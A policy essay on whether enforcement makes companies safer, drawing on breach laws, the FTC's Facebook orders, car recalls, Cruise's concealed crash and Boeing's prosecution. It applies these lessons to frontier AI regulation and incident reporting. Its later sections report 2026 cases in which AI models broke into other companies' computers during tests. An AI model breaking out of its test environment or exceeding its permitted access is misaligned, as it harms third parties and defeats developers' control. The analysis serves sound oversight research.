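Data breach laws make it possible to test whether a law increases safety investment by looking at something companies must spend time or money on. California passed the first in 2002, requiring companies to tell customers when someone had stolen their data, and every other state had followed by 2018. Legislators hoped embarrassment would lead companies to improve their security.

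Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, tested this with records from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of websites along with details of their server software. Old software often has known security holes, and updating it takes work. The study compared Californian businesses with similar ones elsewhere, before and after California's law. It used mostly local businesses such as restaurants and clinics, because a national retailer in Texas would also have had Californian customers to notify.

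Californian businesses that used Apache, then the most popular server software, ran versions 1.7% to 2.8% newer than they otherwise would have. The lower figure is about ten days, compared with an average version age of 19 months. For businesses with more than 250 employees, the difference was 6.6% to 7.9%. There was no significant effect for businesses using Microsoft's servers, but the records showed only major versions of that software and would have missed most small updates.

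A ten-day difference in the age of software is small. Murciano-Goroff also found that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicised hack, and if that relationship were causal, software ten days newer would cut the odds by only about 0.3%. The companies could have improved their security in ways that weren't recorded. But all the affected businesses were in California, so something else that happened there might explain even this small change.

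Other research points to larger responses. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that companies were more likely to increase investment in cybersecurity after these laws passed. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies also held more cash, perhaps to pay for breaches instead of preventing them.

The effect on victims is also uncertain. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average between 2002 and 2009. They explained that this could happen without any company improving its security, because people who learn of a breach can cancel their cards or freeze their credit.

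Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied a longer period, from 2005 to 2019, and found no fall in the number or size of breaches, even in states that let victims sue. Counting breaches is a poor test, though, because a law that forces companies to report them makes more of them visible. Vaaler and Greenwood tried to correct for this by excluding breaches that came to light through state attorneys general, and still found no effect.

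They also reproduced the early fall in identity theft but found no significant change over the whole period. Their estimate was a fall of about 3%, with a margin of error from a fall of nearly 9% to a rise of about 2%. This does not refute the earlier result, because the laws may have had no long-run effect or may have kept working about as well as Romanosky and colleagues thought.

The laws also differ from state to state, which provides evidence that bears more directly on enforcement. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effect of individual provisions by comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted average of states that had not.

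| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify customers | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Deadline for notifying customers | −9.3% |
| Private right of action | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

Requiring companies to report every breach to a regulator makes careless companies much easier to catch, so the expected-penalty formula would predict that provision's large effect. But Kesari could not tell whether it worked by deterring companies or by getting better warnings to consumers.

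A right to sue is a credible threat only if people can win, which probably explains why the private right of action had a small effect while Illinois has seen so many lawsuits. A victim of identity theft has to show which company lost the data and what the loss cost them, while a plaintiff in Illinois can claim a fixed sum without proving harm.

Publicity may also be a weaker penalty than legislators assumed. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found that a retailer lost no revenue after disclosing a breach. The study covers only one retailer, but if its customers are typical, L in the formula is small and a notification law needs to be backed by fines or lawsuits. All of these studies test the effect of passing a law or provision, so they are weak evidence about enforcement.

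### Facebook's two orders

The FTC punished Facebook twice, first lightly and then heavily. In 2012 it finalised a consent order over claims that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. Facebook paid no fine, but it had to stop misleading users, set up a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to review the programme every two years for 20 years. The main threat was that the FTC could seek large civil penalties if Facebook broke the order.

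That threat did not work well. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had kept telling users they could share their information only with friends, while letting apps their friends used collect it. Through one such app, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million people. PwC, which assessed Facebook's privacy controls, reported that they were working effectively between 2015 and 2017, a period when Facebook already knew about the app.

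In July 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion settlement. Axios' *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement over biometric data* (2024) still ranked it as the company's largest with federal or state authorities. A new 20-year order required Facebook to review the privacy risks of each new product, create an independent privacy committee on its board, and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify its compliance every quarter. Zuckerberg could face personal penalties for a false certification.

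On the favourable reading, the settlement led Meta to build a very large privacy programme. Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. By the end of 2023, the number of people working mainly on privacy in its product, engineering and operations teams had grown from a couple of hundred to more than 3,000. Few other penalties have been followed by anywhere near as much investment in safety.

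Facebook may instead have treated the penalty as a cost of doing business. Five billion dollars was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, or less than three months' profit. Its share price rose when news of the settlement leaked. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, and one, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did nothing to change the business model behind the violations. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order too, citing gaps that an independent assessor had found in the privacy programme. Meta called the accusation a political stunt.

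The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the $5 billion payment and the order had different effects. Facebook could absorb the payment, and investors had expected something like it since April, when the company told them to prepare for $3 billion to $5 billion. The privacy programme came from the order's detailed instructions, which Facebook had to pay to carry out. But the 2012 order had also required a programme, so instructions alone were not enough. The 2019 instructions were far more specific and newly required Zuckerberg to certify compliance, and by then Facebook had seen the FTC collect a penalty.

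It is hard to say how much of the spending was due to the FTC. The GDPR had taken effect a year earlier, California's privacy law was about to take effect, and Cambridge Analytica had caused a worldwide scandal over Facebook's handling of data. The $8 billion figure also comes from Meta itself, and some of the money may have paid for work that any company of its size would do. The case is moderate evidence that heavy enforcement raises compliance spending, and much weaker evidence that users' data became safer.

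Some of Facebook's shareholders sued its directors, claiming that the company had overpaid the FTC to keep Zuckerberg from being named personally. The directors denied it and settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, so no court decided whether the claim was true. If it was, the threat to Zuckerberg mattered most in the negotiations, and the company paid extra to remove it at its shareholders' expense.

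## Evidence from cars, robotaxis and aircraft

When a carmaker or aircraft maker skimps on safety, people can die, and the company usually knows about the danger before its regulator does. Transport is therefore a closer comparison for frontier AI than privacy is. Some transport regulators can also stop a company from operating until it satisfies them, a power the FTC never had over Facebook.

### An industry that certifies its own products

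American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards but does not check in advance that a new model meets them, as *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) explains. It buys and tests sample vehicles and investigates complaints. A carmaker that discovers a safety defect has five days to report it, and must then recall the vehicles and repair them for free.

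NHTSA received almost 77,000 complaints in 2014 and had seven to nine analysts to screen them, according to Singh (2021) in *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*. The agency therefore depends heavily on carmakers' honesty.

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was being driven, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. The defect had been linked to 124 deaths (Claims Journal, 2016). GM has said it knew of a problem with some switches as early as 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*. NHTSA had looked into these cars before the recall, but GM had not told the agency about the defect, the U.S. Department of Transportation said.

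NHTSA fined GM $35 million for the delay, the most the law then allowed, in a year when GM's revenue was about $156 billion. The transport secretary, Anthony Foxx, urged Congress to raise the limit to $300 million, AP reported, and in 2015 Congress raised it to $105 million. In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company meets their conditions. NHTSA's fine was about 1.5% of GM's total cost, which Everything PR (2026), a trade site, put at more than $2.35 billion, including compensation for victims.

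Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold carmakers airbags that could explode and spray metal at drivers and passengers. NHTSA imposed a $200 million penalty in November 2015, but Takata would owe most of it only if it broke its settlement. In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion, and five months later it filed for bankruptcy. It could not pay for all the harm its airbags had done, which is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

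### Did the fines lead to more recalls?

NHTSA issued $126 million in fines in 2014, more than in its previous 43 years combined, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Guide to Recent Automotive Industry Fines and Recalls* (2015). Mark Rosekind, who then ran the agency, said such penalties were needed to send "a very clear message to the entire industry". Carmakers started recalling vehicles more often. The averages below use figures from NHTSA (2026), which separates recalls that the agency influenced, typically by investigating first, from those that carmakers began on their own.

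| Vehicle recalls per year, on average | All | Begun without NHTSA's influence | Influenced by NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | 589 | 442 | 147 |
| 2014–2015 | 817 | 715 | 102 |
| 2016–2020 | 861 | 809 | 52 |
| 2021–2025 | 931 | 887 | 44 |

The increase does not appear to continue an older trend. NHTSA's *Vehicle Recall Summary by Year* (2017) lists 600 recalls in 2004 and 629 in 2013, with no steady rise in between. The number of recalls is also a better guide here than the number of vehicles recalled, because GM alone recalled 26 million vehicles in 2014.

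As the deterrence premise predicts, carmakers recalled far more vehicles without waiting for an investigation after some large penalties. But recalls stayed high after the fines became rarer. FairWarning, a news organisation, counted 49 penalties totalling $685 million from 2009 to 2016, and seven totalling $231 million from 2017 to 2020. A settlement with Hyundai and Kia made up $210 million of the later total. The number of penalties slightly overstates how severe enforcement was in the earlier period, because 12 of the 49 were small fines over a government scheme for scrapping old cars.

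One explanation is that the companies had made changes that were hard to undo. GM added 35 safety investigators in 2014, according to Fortune's *The imperfect math of the automobile recall* (2014), and set up a programme for employees and dealers to report safety concerns. A company with more people looking for defects will keep finding them even when it is less afraid of a fine.

The increase also has causes unrelated to fines. Every carmaker that had used Takata's airbags had to recall vehicles, and newer cars contain more software that can go wrong. Carmakers may also time their recalls to follow a rival's. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study of 3,117 recalls over 48 years, found that recalls cluster and that the stock market's reaction depends on a recall's place in the cluster. Joe Hinrichs, then a senior Ford executive, told WardsAuto that the GM scandal had not changed how Ford conducted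 recalls, but he acknowledged that carmakers were scrutinising recall decisions more closely.

Singh tried to isolate the effect of the regulator's threat by modelling recall decisions for each make of car and type of component, allowing for complaints, crashes and how widespread the complaints were. Carmakers were more likely to start a recall when they could expect NHTSA to demand one. Singh inferred these expectations from the model, which is weaker evidence than a direct record of what managers believed. He also found that roughly $417,000 of extra lobbying was associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and that NHTSA seemed to favour companies that lobbied. This fits Stigler's observation that regulated businesses can lower their own chance of a penalty.

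Public alarm also affects recalls. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022) covers 22 car brands from 2009 to 2020. When monthly news reports about the safety of a brand's cars rose from one to nine, the number of vehicles it voluntarily recalled the next month rose by 75% of the average. The effect appeared only for severe defects, and news had no effect on recalls that followed an NHTSA investigation.

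Astvansh and colleagues used press coverage of environmental, social and governance problems at similar carmakers to separate the effect of news from its causes. This coverage should make reporters more interested in a brand without changing its cars. But a scandal at a rival might also make a carmaker expect tougher regulators, so news could increase recalls partly by increasing the fear of enforcement. The two studies make it likely that both enforcement and publicity contributed to the rise in recalls, but they don't show how much each contributed.

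More recalls probably made the roads safer. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert) studied 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer later recalls. However, owners have to bring their cars in, and the average completion rate for recalls issued between 2014 and 2024 ranged from about 62% to 73%. Companies may also volunteer for the recalls that are easier to carry out. *Who initiates recalls and who cares?* (Rupp and Taylor, 2002) used data from 1980 to 1998 and found that manufacturers were more likely than the government to initiate inexpensive recalls.

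### How Cruise lost its permit

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but failed to detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Since 2021, NHTSA had required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Under the version of the requirement then in force, Cruise had to file a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asked for a written description of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

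Cruise employees met NHTSA by video call the next morning. They did not mention the dragging, and technical problems kept the footage of it from playing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day but left the dragging out of its written report. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left it out again on October 11 and first described it in a report on November 3.

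California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars on October 24, calling the cars a danger to the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

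| Date | Authority | Sanction on Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

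The three fines total about $2.1 million, less than one day of the savings GM expected when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. GM had put more than $10 billion into the business and expected to save over $1 billion a year.

GM attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand the business and to growing competition, and Cruise had been losing large sums before the crash. But the suspension had halted Cruise's driverless service while its main rival, Waymo, kept carrying passengers. Losing the permit was probably one major reason Cruise failed.

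The suspension also avoided two weaknesses of fines. Delay makes a fine cheaper, but Cruise lost business every day its permits were suspended. The state also did not have to prove a crime before suspending them. The prosecutors did have to show intent, but the form described Cruise's duty precisely, so they could show that Cruise had knowingly left out required information without having to establish how safe a driverless car should be.

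Yet the threat of suspension did not make Cruise candid. Cruise knew that California used this power, because the state had suspended the driverless permit of another company, Pony.ai, in 2021 after a crash that injured nobody. Cruise's staff may have thought they would lose their permit if they were frank about the dragging. If so, the severity of the sanction could have made them less willing to report the dragging. A regulator can reduce this risk by punishing concealment much more harshly than the accident itself, as Stigler's principle of marginal deterrence implies.

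Rivals later used recalls to fix problems while keeping their cars on the road. Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck. NHTSA also lists a recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. It had refused a request from the school district in Austin, Texas, to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses.

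These recalls are only weak evidence that Cruise's downfall made its rivals more careful. A robotaxi company can usually carry out a recall cheaply by updating its software. NHTSA was also already investigating Waymo over the school buses, and Waymo had expanded more cautiously than Cruise even before the crash.

### Tesla and the crash-reporting order

NHTSA's crash-reporting order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a human to pay attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall to end a two-year investigation. It sent the cars a software update that added warnings and checks.

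Four months later NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update worked, because updated cars had also crashed. By then it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. The threat of enforcement had produced a recall, but Tesla could choose a cheap remedy, and NHTSA had to keep checking whether it worked.

Crash reports are also a poor way to compare companies. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while another carmaker may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The company that monitors its products most closely can therefore appear to have the most dangerous ones. Similarly, an AI company that searches hundreds of millions of test transcripts will have more incidents to disclose than one that does not.

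NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer had to report some minor ones. The agency still enforced the remaining requirements, and that August it began examining why Tesla had filed some reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Boeing and the threat of prosecution

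Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this software, and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement on a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States.

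Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of only $243.6 million. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor. As with Cruise, losing permission to operate had already cost Boeing far more. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, at a cost of roughly $20 billion.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The agreement was about deceiving the government rather than the quality of Boeing's aircraft, so the blowout itself was not the breach.

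Boeing disputed the finding but agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, objecting to the role of diversity in choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have. In May 2025, after a change of administration, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. In return, Boeing would pay the second $243.6 million, add $444.5 million for the crash victims' families, spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, and hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, though he thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe.

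A deferred prosecution agreement resembles the watch list in Harrington's model, and works only if the government punishes a company that breaks the rules again. Boeing's breach cost it more than $1.1 billion in payments and required spending, but did not lead to a conviction, which was the main threat in the agreement.

Other large companies might conclude from the case that a breach will cost them money but that they can negotiate the other consequences, especially if they can wait for new officials. A company that the government relies on might feel even safer, because a conviction can put federal contracts at risk and the United States has few other suppliers of large military aircraft. A frontier developer whose models the armed forces use might reason the same way. This is speculation, since the case ended recently and there is no good evidence of how other companies responded.

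One case also does not show that prosecutors had become lenient towards companies in general. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74 corporate criminal resolutions in 2025, down from 104 in 2024 but not far below the 83 in 2023. These totals include decisions not to prosecute.

The FAA followed through more consistently. After the blowout it limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025, after reviewing the company's production. The limit cost Boeing sales every month, and the company could get it lifted by building aircraft better. A fine no longer gives a company that incentive once it has been paid. The limit was also moderate enough for the FAA to keep in place for well over a year, while a complete halt to production would have been much harder to sustain.

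### What frontier AI has in common with these industries

In late 2026 an American developer needs no general licence to train or release a frontier model, so officials have no permit to suspend. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Florida and the four nonprofits have asked courts to halt development, but the developers can continue unless a judge orders them to stop. A permit for a narrower activity, such as testing models' hacking abilities, would be easier to suspend than permission to develop AI at all, and would have been relevant to the break-ins of 2026.

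AI companies must report some incidents, but the thresholds can be high. NHTSA's order covered many robotaxi crashes in which nobody was hurt, while the injury threshold in California's SB 53 excluded the Hugging Face break-in. Reports are also more useful for enforcement when the law specifies their contents. An AI incident form could ask, for example, what the model accessed, when staff noticed and whether anyone had switched off a monitoring system. It would be much easier to prove that a company left out one of those facts than that it judged risk poorly.

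Physical evidence is the hardest feature to reproduce for AI. After the Alaska Airlines blowout, a schoolteacher found the missing panel in his garden. Investigators worked out from the panel and a factory photograph that four bolts had been missing, although Boeing could not find a record of the work. Most of the evidence about an AI test is on the developer's computers, and even a developer that wants to find an incident can miss it, as Anthropic did with its fourth case. A break-in leaves traces with the victim, as it did at Hugging Face. But a safety test that a company never ran leaves no such traces, so officials would have to learn of it from an inspection or an employee.

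## When enforcement produces paperwork or silence instead of safety

A company can respond to the threat of enforcement by reducing its risk of a penalty without making anyone safer. It may find it cheaper to build a record that will impress a court, or to stop looking for problems that officials could use against it.

### Compliance programmes for show

American law often treats a company more leniently if it has an "effective" compliance programme, which usually includes a code of conduct, staff training and a way to make complaints. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), argued that this encourages programmes that only look effective, because a court can easily check that a programme exists but can rarely tell whether it works. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy the visible parts of a programme, carry on as before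 and expect a smaller penalty. Honest companies buy them too, since any large company will eventually employ someone who breaks the law.

Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of programme that federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that it deterred lawbreaking. M. Cash Mathews compared the conduct codes of 485 companies with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. Marie McKendall and colleagues found that the programmes made no difference overall to violations of workplace-safety law, but that companies with more of the recommended measures had more wilful and repeat violations. They suspected that some companies used their programmes to hide what managers knew. Some companies might instead have set up programmes because inspectors kept catching them. The studies are decades old, so they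 are better evidence that a programme can fail than that most fail today.

Judges may nevertheless accept such programmes as proof of good conduct. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated simply because it had a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy. They did this most when the plaintiff had little clout and when the case depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that employers fared much better when judges relied on such procedures uncritically. Some of those employers may have had stronger cases. But if the procedures themselves swayed judges, an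 employer could reduce its chance of losing in court without treating anyone better.

The same thing could happen with AI, because a judge can't easily observe how carefully a developer tests its models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI Act and three other areas of regulation, including data protection and British financial services, and found that all of them rely mainly on companies' own risk management systems. A published safety framework, a risk committee and a long test report could come to count as evidence of safety whatever their quality. Facebook's outside assessor, for example, called its privacy controls effective during a period when the company already knew about the Cambridge Analytica app. NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that governments should not exempt a company from liability just because it has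 a programme that looks effective.

Fear of lawsuits can also make a genuine programme less useful. A consultant asked managers at Lucky Stores, a supermarket chain, for an example of a stereotype, and in 1992 a federal court admitted as evidence some remarks about women they had made in response. Krawiec reports that lawyers later advised companies to discourage open discussion in diversity training and to write materials with a lawsuit in mind. Such training is less likely to produce evidence against the company, but it is probably also less likely to uncover a problem.

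### Why a company may prefer not to look

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, turned this worry into an economic model. Suppose a brokerage firm, which is liable for its brokers' crimes even if it tries to stop them, is deciding whether to record their phone calls to catch fraud. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Recording makes brokers more likely to be caught, so fewer of them commit fraud. This lowers the fines the firm can expect.
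2. Some brokers commit fraud anyway, and the recordings make it easier for prosecutors to prove. This raises the fines the firm can expect.
3. If the second effect is larger, recording increases the firm's expected fines, and the firm is better off not recording.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, gave numerical examples of both outcomes. The table adds a fine of $10 million per offence.

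| The company's choice | Offences | Chance that officials detect each one | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 1 in 5 | $10 million |
| Monitoring that exposes many offences but prevents few | 3 | 1 in 2 | $15 million |
| Monitoring that prevents more offences and exposes fewer | 2 | 1 in 3 | $6.7 million |

When monitoring exposes many offences and prevents few, a larger fine gives the company more reason not to monitor, so no fine is large enough to make it do so. At $100 million per offence, the company expects to pay $100 million if it doesn't monitor and $150 million if it does.

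Even when monitoring lowers a company's expected fines, the company may do too little of it. Suppose each offence does $10 million of harm, and the government sets the fine at $30 million because it catches one offence in three when the company monitors. Without monitoring, there are five offences and the government catches only one in five, so the company's expected fines are $30 million. With monitoring, there are two offences and expected fines are $20 million. Monitoring prevents $30 million of harm but saves the company only $10 million in expected fines, so the company would turn down a $20 million monitoring system that would be worth the money to society.

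The model assumes that officials can obtain what a company learns about itself, and they often can, through a subpoena or an employee who reports the company. Arlen and Kraakman cite a case in which the government used the trading firm Princeton Newport's own records and taped phone calls against it. It is much harder to establish how often companies avoid monitoring because of this risk, since a company is unlikely to write down that it chose not to look.

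Arlen and Kraakman also distinguished monitoring from preventive measures, which make an offence harder to commit without making it easier to detect. Strict liability encourages prevention because it helps the company avoid fines without creating new evidence against itself. Strict liability for what models do would therefore give AI developers a good reason to seal their test environments, which is prevention, but might discourage them from searching old test transcripts for break-ins, which is monitoring.

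The comparison with employees is imperfect because fear of prosecution may make brokers behave better but doesn't affect an AI model. Searching transcripts therefore makes later incidents less likely only if engineers use what they find to fix the model or the test.

### Lower penalties for companies that look

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to set a high fine and reduce it for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. The reduction must outweigh the extra risk of being caught. Suppose monitoring costs $4 million and three offences still occur, half of which officials detect. If the full fine is $10 million, monitoring saves the company money only if its reduced fine is below $4 million per offence, a reduction of more than 60%.

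The government could also raise the standard fine to $20 million and halve it for companies that monitor. A company would then expect to pay $20 million if it didn't monitor and $19 million, including the cost of monitoring, if it did. So the remedy doesn't require leniency overall. Arlen and Kraakman wanted even a company that did everything right to keep paying for the harm its business caused, so that it would still invest in prevention.

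Federal sentencing guidelines have offered discounts of this kind since 1991. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argued that the discounts are too small, especially for large companies whose managers took part in the crime, even though prosecutors most need the company's help in those cases. Crimes at listed companies went on for as long after 1991 as before, which suggests that the discounts did not lead companies to find and report crimes sooner. In 1999 the Justice Department began offering a much bigger reward by encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that monitored themselves, reported crimes and cooperated.

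Reducing fines for companies that report their own crimes can weaken deterrence, because executives usually own shares and lose money when their company is fined. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* describes a model in which a moderate discount deters executives less than a small or large one, since it may be large enough to soften the punishment but too small to make the company report. Harsh penalties can also backfire. The law professors Hamdani and Klement argued that a penalty severe enough to destroy a professional firm, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage people inside such firms from monitoring one another.

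Any discount for having a compliance programme also brings back Krawiec's problem, since someone has to judge whether the programme is real. A discount for reporting incidents is harder to exploit, because officials can check whether the incident happened and whether the company left anything out.

### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but it had no way to share the details with everyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

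The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a reporting system for such near misses. It decided people would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them, so NASA has run the system since 1976. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can report a hazard or a mistake, even their own. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the sender, who can keep it as proof of the report.

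FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what a person gains by reporting and where the protection ends.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The report describes an unintentional violation | The FAA may not use the report to penalise anyone |
| The FAA learns of the violation from another source | It can still find a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported within 10 days and had no other violation in the past five years |
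| The violation was deliberate | No waiver |
| The report describes a crime or an accident | NASA passes it to the authorities with the names included |

The waiver used to be broader. By the late 1970s the FAA thought it was interfering with enforcement and proposed narrowing it, which angered the aviation community. The present rules are a compromise. People lose very little by reporting an honest mistake, but reporting does little to help anyone who broke the rules on purpose.

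The system has collected more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA has used them to send over 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. The reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. About 42% of reports involve no rule-breaking, according to the pilots' association AOPA, so many people report without needing the waiver. In a study for the US nuclear regulator, The Aerospace Corporation judged the system successful, fairly cheap and widely accepted.

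None of this shows how many lives the system has saved, and NASA says nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that the agency does not verify the reports. Fewer than 20% of them enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. The reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could collect the near misses that California's SB 53 leaves out, such as a model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. But anonymity would be harder to protect. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a report about one of their tests might point to a team of ten, while thousands of pilots might have made the mistake described in an aviation report. The waiver for pilots who report also covers only FAA penalties. An AI developer would still have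 to worry about state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, unless a legislature protected the reports from them too.

### Did safety frameworks become vaguer once they were binding?

SB 53 makes the largest developers' safety frameworks binding, which gives those developers a reason to promise less or word their promises more loosely. Some developers loosened their commitments around the time the law took effect, but it is hard to attribute this to the law.

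OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 was signed. In the new version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That version also contained the wording on long-range autonomy that OpenAI later called ambiguous, when the Midas Project accused it of violating SB 53. The wording may have helped OpenAI in the dispute, but SB 53 can't have caused the ambiguity.

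In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. In February 2026, it rewrote the voluntary policy. It dropped a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did, and added a commitment to publish regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic attributed the change to competition and the lack of government action. If legal risk had been the main reason, it would have made more sense to weaken the compliance framework, which SB 53 made binding.

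Having two documents could still weaken the law over time, because a company can put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one. If it broke those promises, though, a state could argue that the company had deceived its customers.

SB 53 also discourages vagueness in some ways. A framework has to cover certain subjects, including the risks of models that a company uses only internally, and a company that materially changes its framework has to publish its reasons within 30 days. This makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a promise disappears. The evidence that binding frameworks became vaguer is weak, because it comes from a few documents and competition between the companies was intensifying over the same period.

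### Disclosure after the subpoenas

The break-ins of 2026 partly test Arlen's argument, because the companies found several of them by searching their own records. Officials soon demanded documents from OpenAI about its incident, which showed other developers what might follow if they kept searching.

Anthropic widened its search anyway and disclosed a fourth incident about two weeks after Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI. While under investigation by several states, OpenAI also disclosed the incident that had led it to pause training in September. From the public record, disclosures appear to have become fuller after the investigations began.

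This is weak evidence that companies were not afraid to look for incidents. The early subpoenas all went to OpenAI, so Anthropic may not have expected one. A company whose model has broken into someone else's computers also has to consider that the victim may find out first, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic had already published three cases and would have looked much worse if somebody else had revealed a fourth. Outsiders also cannot count the incidents that companies chose not to look for.

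In its subpoena, Alabama asks for the names of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about model testing. An engineer who expects to be on such a list may mention a problem in conversation instead of writing it down. There is no public evidence that this has happened. If it did, managers could more easily ignore the warning, and investigators would find less in later investigations.

### Making it harder to stay silent

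Under a duty to report incidents, a company that says nothing risks a penalty for its silence as well as for the incident. Prosecutors could act against Cruise largely because its crash report left out a fact that the form required. But a company can report only what it knows, so a reporting duty alone may give it another reason not to look for incidents. To avoid this, the law could also require developers to keep records of dangerous tests and search them for signs that a model escaped.

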